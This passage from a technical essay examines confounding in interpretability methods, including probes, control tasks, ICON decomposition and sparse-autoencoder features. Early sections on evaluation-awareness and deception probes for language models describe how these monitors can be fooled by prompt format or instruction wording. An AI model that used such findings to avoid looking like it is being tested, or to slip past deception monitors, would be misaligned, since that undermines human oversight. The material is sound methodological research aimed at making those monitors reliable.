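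5. Inspect the constructed examples. DeepSeek had sometimes filled in an answer while rewriting a message. With these leaked answers present, the usual probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed them, it classified 94–95% that way, so the leak had hidden part of the effect of format.
6. Fit one probe on the usual contrast and another on all four cells, and report every cell separately.

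The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, free text | Ordinary use, free text | Ordinary use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe misclassified 94.5% of the reformatted chat messages as tests and missed every test in free text. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone, without a template, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout, not the writing style. Fitting the probe on all four cells, which Devbunova calls paired training, reduced the error on reformatted messages to 7.2%.

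That second probe is weaker evidence that the model represents being tested. The opening line of a dialogue is a rough stand-in for a casually worded test. DeepSeek's rewrites filled only one of the four cells, and the length matching covered only the two natural cells. The probe could therefore have relied on DeepSeek's style among the benchmark-format prompts, and on the subject matter or length of MuTual's lines among the free-text ones. The held-out prompts came from the same four sources, so testing on them wouldn't reveal this. Devbunova tested one model with linear probes and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

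In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the same four kinds of prompt to a range of open models and asked the models themselves to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.491 on the crossed prompts, because it also sorted them by format. So the confusion isn't limited to probes or to one model.

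### The wording of the contrast prompt

Researchers often create the examples for a concept vector by wrapping the same tasks in two prompts, one that evokes the concept and one that doesn't. These examples can't be used to distinguish the concept from anything else that differs between the two prompts.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this matters for evaluation awareness. Noël paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, and wrapped all 36 pairs around identical task text. Noël then derived a direction from each pair in each model and scored it by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, at the best layer, on a separate set of 400 prompts.

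Other researchers had used such scores to study whether larger models are more aware of tests. Noël tried this on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 when the contrast was between a monitored trial and an agent partway through a job, but −0.82 when a private everyday chat replaced the agent. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign, and both results fall within the range Noël found.

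Much of the correlation was reproducible, even though it was calculated across only four models. When Noël split the 400 prompts in half and calculated each pair's slope on each half, the slopes correlated at 0.78. The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions built from the same wording and different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

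Noël then divided the variance in the scores by source, and the models themselves accounted for 0.8% of it. Much more came from the interaction between wording and model, meaning that different wordings put the models in a different order. The effect on reliability, the share of the variance in the averaged scores that reflects stable differences between models, follows from a formula:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

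Here M is the variance between models, W the variance from the interaction of wording and model, I the variance from the interaction of test items and model, and R the remainder. There are k wordings and n batches of test items. In Noël's data W was 13.4 times I. With one wording and one batch, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

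Noël estimates that about nine wordings would reach the conventional standard of 0.80 if models differ as much as published scores suggest. The percentages come from four models in one family. Two other families showed the same pattern, but with effects of different sizes.

Wording matters just as much for deception probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 2,000 probes to tell whether Gemma-2-9B had received an honest or a deceptive instruction. They varied the pair of instructions, the facts in the training examples, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the training facts explained 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

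A probe of this kind could also be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Suppose a model lies at rate h under the honest instruction and rate d under the deceptive one, with equal numbers of trials for each. Jayabahu shows that the labels "told to lie" and "lied" then agree on a fraction ½[(1 − h) + d] of trials. In one test, Gemma never lied under the honest instruction and lied 89% of the time under a mild deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 94.5% of trials. At that rate, finding 25 disagreements would take about 455 trials.

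The prompts used to score a probe can have the same problem. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the tests from the ordinary requests in the 400 scoring prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Nayan and colleagues used the same collection and found that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they reworded held-out prompts, even though the rewording made one model's own answers worse than chance. The probe may have detected a stable representation of being tested, or some surface difference may have survived the rewording.

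When the difference between two sets of items defines the property, *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends using both a probe fitted on randomised labels and the strongest possible classifier built from the sets' surface differences as controls.

### Choosing how to separate the labels

An auditor can separate a concept from a confounder in several ways, and most audits will need more than one of them.

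| Option | What the auditor does | Cost | Artefacts it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Fills every combination of concept and confounder | High, since each extra yes/no confounder doubles the number of cells | Poor stand-ins in cells that rarely occur |
| Matching | Selects examples so that both classes have the same spread of the confounder | Low if the records exist | Untypical examples, and differences that nobody recorded |
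| Rewriting | Changes one property of existing examples | Low for text | Unintended changes and the rewriter's own style |
| Resampling | Drops examples until the confounder is equally common in both classes | Little work, but can waste most of the data | Heavy reliance on a few odd examples |
| Randomising | Sets the confounder by chance while creating the data | Requires control over how the data arise | Unnatural inputs or a harder task |

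**Crossing** gives the clearest comparison but soon becomes impractical as candidates are added. Crossing the diagnosis with all eight candidates listed for skin photographs, each with two values, would need 512 cells. It makes more sense to cross only the most worrying candidate and match or randomise the others.

**Matching** controls only for the quantity the auditor measured. For example, two prompts with the same number of characters can still have different numbers of tokens. In the skin photographs, an auditor could match benign and malignant lesions on clinic and age, but an unrecorded difference in lighting would remain.

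**Rewriting** texts with a language model can produce thousands of pairs cheaply, but the model usually changes more than it is told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* using a reward model, a network whose scores for answers are used to train a language model. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one case the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model gave reviews lower scores for beginning with a vowel.

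The solution was to rewrite the review again so that it began with a vowel. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, and comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of zero, because neither had typos. This works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the concept. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. Having DeepSeek reword the benchmark questions too would have improved the crossed prompts about evaluation in the same way, because its style would no longer have distinguished the questions from the reformatted chat messages.

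**Resampling** uses only real examples. To balance pigment a and lens mark c in the 1,000 photographs, an auditor would keep all 100 where they disagree and only 100 of the 900 where they agree, discarding 80% of the data. Choosing which examples to keep can also create a new correlation, as it did in the archive of lesions and rulers.

A language model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so a probe for correctness may instead detect the model's judgement of its answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines this problem using a small set of naturally occurring cases in which the model's judgement is wrong. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models, kept the questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and asked the model to judge its own answers.

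The informative cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu built directions from correctness labels alone, on either mathematics or questions about films, and tested them on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the directions tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874, so they followed the model's judgments more than the facts. Such disagreements can be scarce, however. In some follow-up tests, only 4 or 13 rejected correct answers remained, and the results were inconclusive.

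**Randomising** is the only option that also breaks links with causes nobody thought of. Jayabahu used it to keep a probe for the model's answer from relying on the letter the model was about to output. On every trial, the prompt assigned two new letters to the values 0 and 1, so the output letter was nearly uncorrelated with the answer.

This may have made the game harder to learn. Only one of the four model families learned to deceive rivals reliably with the original rewards. Two of the others always gave rivals the same answer, which was a lie about half the time. Both passed the check for a fixed letter because the letter for that answer kept changing. Splitting the lies by the secret bit exposed the constant answer. One of these models lied on every rival trial when the bit was 0 and on none when it was 1.

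An auditor can paste a lens mark onto a random half of the photographs, but a pasted mark may not look like a real one. If none of these options is possible, the auditor has to adjust for the correlation statistically.

### Checklist

- List every label that agrees with the concept on the fitting data, including the format, the instruction and the expected answer.
- Count the disagreements in each class before fitting a probe, and collect more if there are only a few.
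- If a language model rewrites the examples in one cell, have it rewrite the other cells too, and look for leaked answers.
- Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only surface features and with a probe fitted on shuffled labels.
- Report the result for every cell, because an average can hide a cell in which the probe is always wrong.
- Try several contrast prompts and report all the scores.
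- When comparing prompts or training stages, report both a frozen probe and refitted ones.
- Keep at least one source or template entirely out of the fitting data.

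## Measuring what a layer encodes when the concepts are correlated

Auditors can rarely separate every candidate confounder from the concept in their test data, so they usually have to work with correlated labels. Suppose a layer has a single neuron whose activation equals a, the feature from earlier that agrees with c in 90% of cases. A probe for c can still guess that c equals the activation, and it will be right on 900 of the 1,000 photographs. Its R², the share of the variance in c that it explains, is 0.64, the square of the 0.8 correlation between a and c.

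On balanced data, where a and c agree half the time, the same probe's accuracy falls to 50%. Holding a fixed in the original photographs also shows that the layer adds no information about c once a is known. Of the 500 photographs with a = +1, 450 have c = +1 and 50 have c = −1, but the activation is +1 in all of them, so it can't distinguish the two groups.

### Why scores rise with correlations in the audit data

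If a and c agree on a share p of the audit data, with p at least 0.5, the probe for c has an accuracy of p and an R² of (2p − 1)². For the same model, R² is therefore 0.16 at 70% agreement and 0.96 at 99%. Two hospitals that audit one model on their own photographs could get very different scores for the lens mark.

Concept vectors have the same problem. The average activation is 0.8 over the photographs with c = +1 and −0.8 over the rest, so the concept vector for c has a length of 1.6. The vector for a has a length of 2 and points the same way. After scaling to unit length, the two are identical, so any test of how the output responds to a step along the vector gives c the same score as a. If the model uses only a, the test will wrongly suggest that it also uses c.

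Rane and colleagues describe a case from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Erogullari and colleagues had trained concept vectors for beards and neckties, both of which appear almost only on men. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and pushing an image generator along the necktie vector also produced facial hair.

### Control tasks

The mildest correction checks whether the probe has learned the task itself instead of reading information the layer encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and used that label for every occurrence of the word. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising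 each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it could memorise almost anything. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

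However, the probe isn't always the cause of a high score on random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model by prompting it reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task. Each random label is a function of the word, and the representation usually encodes the word.

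An ordinary control task doesn't correct for confounding either. If the auditor labels the 1,000 photographs at random, a probe on the neuron that equals a will get about 50% of new photographs right. The probe for c gets 90%, so its selectivity is about 40 points, even though the layer doesn't separately encode c.

Shuffling the labels only among examples with the same value of the confounder solves this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for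 one model and 0.263 for the other. For the photographs, this means shuffling the labels for c among photographs with the same value of a. A probe fitted to the shuffled labels also scores about 90%, which correctly reduces the selectivity to zero.

### Conditional probing

Instead of shuffling, the auditor can give the probe the confounder directly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train two probes, one on a baseline B together with the representation φ and one on B with zeros in place of φ. The score is the difference between them:

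Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

To test the layer for c, we would set B to the recorded value of a. Both probes score 90%, so the difference is zero. Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits, by how much a given family of probes can reduce uncertainty about the property. On that scale, the layer provides 0.53 bits about c by itself and none once a is known.

The more common approach is to train one probe on the representation alone and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the baseline probe's score from the representation probe's. This can hide real information. Suppose a representation stores a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Because most words aren't ambiguous, its probe would score lower than one trained on a baseline that identifies the word. The difference would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline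 lacks. Conditional probing measures that additional information.

This settled a question that the control tasks had raised about ELMo. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning on the word gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a later language model with twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information seemed to decline in the later layers. Conditioning showed that most of the information that declined was already available from the word itself.

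The correction is reliable only if the confounder is recorded accurately. Suppose the labels for the pigment pattern a are wrong on 10% of photographs, independently of everything else. The recorded label then agrees with c 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Adding the layer, which encodes the true a, raises the accuracy to 90%. The layer therefore appears to add eight percentage points of accuracy in predicting c, when it only encodes a more accurately than the label does. Labelling errors also affect the methods below.

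### Predicting the activations from the concepts

The next two methods work in the opposite direction, predicting the activations from all the concepts at once and measuring how much worse the prediction gets when one concept is left out.

Partial R² is the drop in R² when the auditor removes one concept from a linear regression that contains them all. For the layer that equals a, removing c leaves R² at 1, so c scores zero. Removing a lowers R² from 1 to 0.64, because c partly predicts a, so a scores only 0.36 even though it fully determines the activation. If a and c had a correlation of 0.99, a would score 0.02. A low partial R² can therefore mean that a concept is irrelevant or that it is highly correlated with another concept on the list.

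An encoding probe applies the same idea to whole groups of features and tests the regression on held-out data. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used one on wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes on the best layers identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the higher speaker score doesn't show that the model mostly represents who is talking. When Shen and colleagues predicted the activations from acoustic, phonetic and speaker features, leaving out the speaker features worsened the predictions less than leaving out either of the other groups.

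The results from the two directions differed most in a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers more accurately than guessing the most common sound, but removing the phonetic features barely affected the reconstruction. The analysis of BERT, a text model, tested whether grammar is decodable only because it correlates with the words. Removing the grammatical features made the reconstruction worse even when the word features remained, so the representation evidently contained some grammatical information that those word features didn't supply.

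Comparisons between groups of features need care because a larger group can explain more. Shen and colleagues described each word with 100 numbers. When they compressed these to 25, the words' contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 it fell to 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features. Lampinen and colleagues found that complicated features take up little variance even in networks that depend on them, so a small contribution doesn't show that the model doesn't use a feature.

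### Decoding weights and activation patterns

A linear probe has one weight per neuron, and it's tempting to assume that the neurons with large weights are the ones that carry the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this fails, using recordings from the brain. Suppose one sensor picks up the signal of interest plus a heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat:

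- x₁ = s + d
- x₂ = d

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second sensor's reading from the first, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The sensors' weights are then 1 and −1, which are equally large even though the second sensor contains no signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide which tissue to spare could cut in the wrong place.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, a variable that improves a prediction without being predictive on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may still need the patient's age to interpret the reading. In a skin classifier, a probe for melanoma might put a large weight on a neuron that tracks the lighting only because this cancels the effect of lighting on other neurons.

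Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly each channel changes with the decoded signal. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix of the channels times the weights:

pattern ∝ Σₓw = Cov(x, wᵀx)

In the example, wᵀx is s. If s and d are unrelated, the covariance of s with x₁ equals the variance of s, and its covariance with x₂ is zero, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be. In another of their examples, the best classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, although the first correlated at 0.83 with the label and the second at only 0.04. The conversion again gave (1, 0). *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for a two-feature classifier and finds that permutation importance, which scrambles one feature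 at a time, can still assign importance to the suppressor.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies this to concept vectors, building them from patterns instead of classifier weights. That makes sense for suppressors, but it doesn't remove confounding and can make it worse. In a layer with two neurons, one equal to a and the other to c, the weights for decoding c are (0, 1), which correctly ignore the first neuron. The pattern is (0.8, 1), because the first neuron also tends to be high when c is high.

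Comparing a neuron's probe weight with its pattern can help identify its role. A neuron with a large weight and no pattern is probably a suppressor. If the pattern is strong but the weight is zero, the neuron may carry a correlated concept or duplicate a neuron the probe already uses.

### How ICON divides up a layer

ICON decomposition, the method that Rane and colleagues tested on the skin photographs with inserted lenses, divides the variance of a layer among all the concepts at once. "ICON" is short for "independent canonical concepts". It works as follows:

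1. Put the layer's activations for the audit images in a matrix H and the concept labels in a matrix C, with the outcome (here, the diagnosis) as an extra column of C. Scale every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find a weighted sum of the neurons, Hu, and a weighted sum of the concepts, Cv, that have the largest possible covariance, with u and v both of length 1. This is the partial least squares step.
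3. Subtract from H whatever Hu predicts linearly, and from C whatever Cv predicts. Look for the next pair in what remains, and stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between H and C.
4. For each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights in v. Regress Hu on the top concept, then add the others one at a time, crediting each with the extra variance it explains.
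5. Convert the credits into shares of the total variance of H and add them up over the pairs.

The weighted sums of neurons are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up without double counting. In symbols, the importance of concept k is

Imp(k) = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H)

where γᵢ holds the coefficients that predict each neuron from the i-th weighted sum, and ΔSSᵢₖ is the extra variance that concept k explained in step 4. The importances and the unexplained share add up to 1. This makes layers comparable, and a large unexplained share warns the auditor that the list of concepts accounts for little of what the layer contains.

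Including the outcome matters because many concepts correlate with it. If a network diagnoses melanoma well, its activations must correlate with melanoma, and so with everything that correlates with melanoma in the audit data. When the outcome is on the list, a concept is credited only with what a stronger variable hasn't already explained.

The table shows how these methods' scores differ for a layer with one neuron, when the neuron equals a and when it equals 3a + 2c. It leaves out the outcome for simplicity. R² alone uses one concept at a time. Shapley R² averages a concept's extra contribution over every order in which the concepts could enter the regression. The last row is the share of the neuron's variance that comes from changing one feature by itself.

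| Score | Neuron = a: a | Neuron = a: c | Neuron = 3a + 2c: a | Neuron = 3a + 2c: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² alone | 1 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Partial R² | 0.36 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Shapley R² | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| ICON | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Changing one feature | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

ICON gives the right answer for the first neuron, which c does not affect. For the second neuron, it credits concept a about 15 times as much as c, although their effects differ by a factor of just over two. The gap arises because about 79% of the variance is shared, and ICON credits all of it to the concept that enters first. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms, since no calculation can determine which concept should get the shared variance.

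### Simulations with a known answer

To measure ICON's accuracy, Rane and colleagues needed networks for which they knew the true importance of each concept. They generated small artificial images whose shapes, colours and positions depended on a causal graph of 100 concepts. Thirteen concepts affected only the image, and two were confounders that affected both the image and the outcome. The other 85 had no effect on the image, but 60 of them were correlated with a concept that did. The researchers trained 90 networks and calculated the true importances by intervening on the graph.

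The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong. The audits used 500 images and 30 concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (R² alone) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

As the correlation between the irrelevant concepts and the real ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold with ordinary linear probes, but at most 1.2-fold with ICON. The comparison is a little unfair to probes, because their scores were never meant to be shares of variance, but that objection doesn't apply to partial R².

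The simulation also suits ICON's rule of giving shared variance to the stronger variable. The concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, and any concept correlated with one of them had no effect of its own, so the rule was usually right. The simulation didn't include a pair like a and c in the second neuron, where the network carries two correlated concepts. Even so, the error was 0.22, which means that about a fifth of the importance was assigned to the wrong concepts.

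### Lenses and timestamps on skin photographs

On the skin photographs, Rane and colleagues gave ICON nine artefacts and nine diagnostic classes. To compare methods, they rescaled the scores to add up to 100% over these 18 variables. As they raised the share of melanoma training images with a lens from 0% to 90%, ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, and the accuracy that the networks gained from the lens rose to 7 percentage points.

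The researchers then took the network trained without any lenses and audited it on nine sets of photographs, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. This network could not have learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma in training. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers on all nine sets, while the linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%.

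They then added a timestamp to some of the lens pictures and audited a network that had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp. The correlation between the lens and the timestamp ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. Concept vectors made from average activations gave it about 9%, and those made from classifier weights gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the audit set.

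These percentages leave out the share that the 18 variables did not explain, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. Even at the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for one trained with lenses on 40% of the melanomas. ICON still separated the two networks well.

### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues also used ICON on brain scans from UK Biobank, where the correct attribution was unknown. They trained a network to distinguish people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do, and it reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the final layer's variance to sex, and almost nothing to drinking after accounting for sex. A linear probe ranked sex highly too, but it also pointed to drinking, body-mass index and a history of addiction.

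The researchers then trained a second network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy was only 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, although comparing two networks doesn't directly test the first one. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the original sample, about 0.23, also fits ICON's result. If both variables split that sample roughly in half, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the first network.

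The second task was to predict age from a brain scan. Researchers hope to use the gap between predicted and actual age to detect disease, but this would fail if the prediction depended on the scanner or on people's circumstances. The network's average error was 2.89 years. At the output, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance to age and under 1% to the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe gave high scores to employment status (0.36) and sex (0.11), among others. The employment score is easy to explain, because a person's approximate age is a good guide to whether they have retired.

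Rane and colleagues checked the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight in total, in two ways:

- **Breaking the correlation.** They resampled the test participants so that a concept no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error with that on a matched sample. This was possible for six concepts, and the average error changed by at most 0.07 years. It wasn't possible for employment, because the youngest groups contained no retired people.
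- **Testing for dependence given age.** They checked whether the prediction still carried information about a concept after accounting for age and the other seven. It did for the date of the scan, reaction time and how often people drank alcohol, which were ICON's top three. Blood pressure, in the top five of both methods, narrowly missed the threshold.

Neither check found evidence for the concepts that only the probe had ranked highly. But the second check, like ICON, ignores whatever age can explain, so some agreement between them was to be expected.

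The 77% is also limited evidence about the brain, because any network with this accuracy would get a similar figure, whichever features of the scan it used. When the output is a single number and age enters the regression first, age's share is the squared correlation between predicted and actual age.

### Where ICON can mislead

ICON can't identify a confounder that isn't on its list of concepts, and may attribute some of that confounder's variance to a correlated concept that is. Suppose a is the diagnosis, c is the lens mark, and a neuron equals c, but c isn't listed. ICON then attributes 64% of the neuron's variance to the diagnosis and leaves 36% unexplained. An auditor could easily conclude that the model had mostly learned the disease, when it had learned only the lens mark.

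A linear regression can miss a concept that a neuron encodes nonlinearly. If a neuron responds to both very young and very old patients but not to those in between, a linear regression on age may explain none of its activity. ICON counts this activity in the unexplained share, where the auditor can't distinguish it from the effect of a missing concept.

A low ICON score may only mean that a stronger, correlated concept entered first and was credited with the shared variance. To check a particular pair of concepts, an auditor can look at the weights in v, which show which concepts ICON has grouped together, and report partial R² next to the ICON score. For the second neuron above, the partial R² scores are too small but have the same ratio as the true effects.

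Because ICON describes associations, a concept that it finds to explain variance in a layer may not affect the model's output. Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through several layers and then testing the suspicious ones directly, for example on rebalanced data.

In the simulations, partial R² was slightly more accurate than ICON at the output, but ICON did better in hidden layers and with small samples. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images, whereas partial R² needed about 5,000 to do as well one layer before the output. With 500 images and all 100 concepts, ICON's error at that layer stayed around 0.20, while the other methods' errors ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. An auditor with thousands of labelled images and only a few concepts therefore has less reason to prefer ICON.

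## Checking the meaning given to a feature found by contrast or by a sparse autoencoder

Probes and ICON start from concepts that the auditor has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead supplies unnamed features, often tens of thousands of them. Researchers who want the one for a particular concept, such as reasoning, usually look for it by contrast:

1. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it, such as worked solutions and ordinary web pages.
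2. Run the model on both sets and record each feature's strongest activation in each text.
3. Rank the features by how much the two sets differ and keep the top ones.
4. Look at the words that go with each of these features and name it after the concept.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses this approach for topic, formality and sentiment, and checks the features by listing the words each one promotes most. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) instead started from a vocabulary of reasoning words. Amplifying the features they found raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the model's written reasoning 20.5% longer.

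The usual measure for the ranking is Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The two sets of texts differ in much more than the concept. Worked solutions are often longer than web pages, use the first person and contain more words like "wait" and "therefore". Suppose a feature equals 1 if a text contains "wait" and 0 otherwise, and the word appears in 40% of the solutions and 5% of the web pages. Its d is 0.35/0.38, or about 0.92. The feature would be among the top candidates for a reasoning feature, even though it only detects a word.

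Better statistics don't solve this problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares each feature with a synthetic "knockoff" to limit the share of selected features that are there by chance. But a feature that detects the word "wait" could still pass, because "wait" really is more common in the solutions.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours cues

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect features like this. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

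h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in nearly the same form, such as "wait". The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, so its component along each is typically only b/√(k−1) in size.

The autoencoder then chooses coefficients z to minimise

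‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the k directions, the first term is the reconstruction error, and the second charges λ for each unit of coefficient. Because the directions are perpendicular, each coefficient has a simple solution. It is the original amount moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the amount was smaller than that. The cue keeps a − λ/2. The varied part consists of many small amounts, most of which disappear. The expected squared length that survives is at most

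b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k−1) / (2b)

The preserved share of the varied part's squared length falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. For example, if a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the penalty takes 0.25 off every amount. The cue's coefficient is then 0.75, which preserves 56% of its squared length. For the varied part, the preserved share is 42% with 4 directions, 15% with 16 and only 0.2% with 100.

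Many autoencoders have no such penalty and keep only the K largest coefficients. Ma and colleagues show that the share of the varied part they preserve is at most K/(k−1) × (2 ln(2(k−1)) + 2). With K = 10 coefficients and k = 1,000 directions, this limit is about 17%.

The model partly assumes its conclusion, because it makes the cue the only thing that all the reasoning has in common. If there were also a stable direction for, say, checking a result, the penalty would preserve it just as well. The model also assumes the directions are known, whereas a real autoencoder has to learn them. Ma and colleagues use the model only to motivate their experiments.

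### Injecting a few words

They took 1,000 texts from each of two collections of written reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions, and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of mostly ordinary text. They cut all the texts into 64-token pieces, which removed the difference in length but not in vocabulary. For each model, layer and reasoning collection, they selected up to 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. The average Cohen's d of these groups ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments.

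For each candidate, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of these, typically three tokens, into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, including putting the words at the start and replacing random words, and counted only the result from the one with the largest effect.

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the injection, counting any increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations as a response. Adding eight configurations with other models or other ways of ranking features widened the range to between 43% and 96%. Large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, occurred in 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations and in as few as 1% in Gemma-2-2B, a small model.

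With 500 texts in each group, even the small effects are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison was with untouched text, so some of these effects could come from inserting any out-of-place words. In one configuration with relatively weak effects, injection raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning, so a few very active features probably account for much of the match in the averages.

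### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then examined the candidates that had not responded to injection, taking at most 20 from each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, each feature's top words and most activating passages, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- **False positives** are texts without reasoning that fit the guess. They counted if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning.
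- **False negatives** are paraphrases of the most activating reasoning. They counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once three of each had succeeded. It then classified the feature using all the evidence.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations or the 126 tested in the others met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. One feature responded to the pattern "To do this, you first need to", including in a text telling tourists how to reach a ruined temple. Another responded to words like "separately" and "individually", whether the text was about multiplying numbers or packing china.

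### How much the failures show

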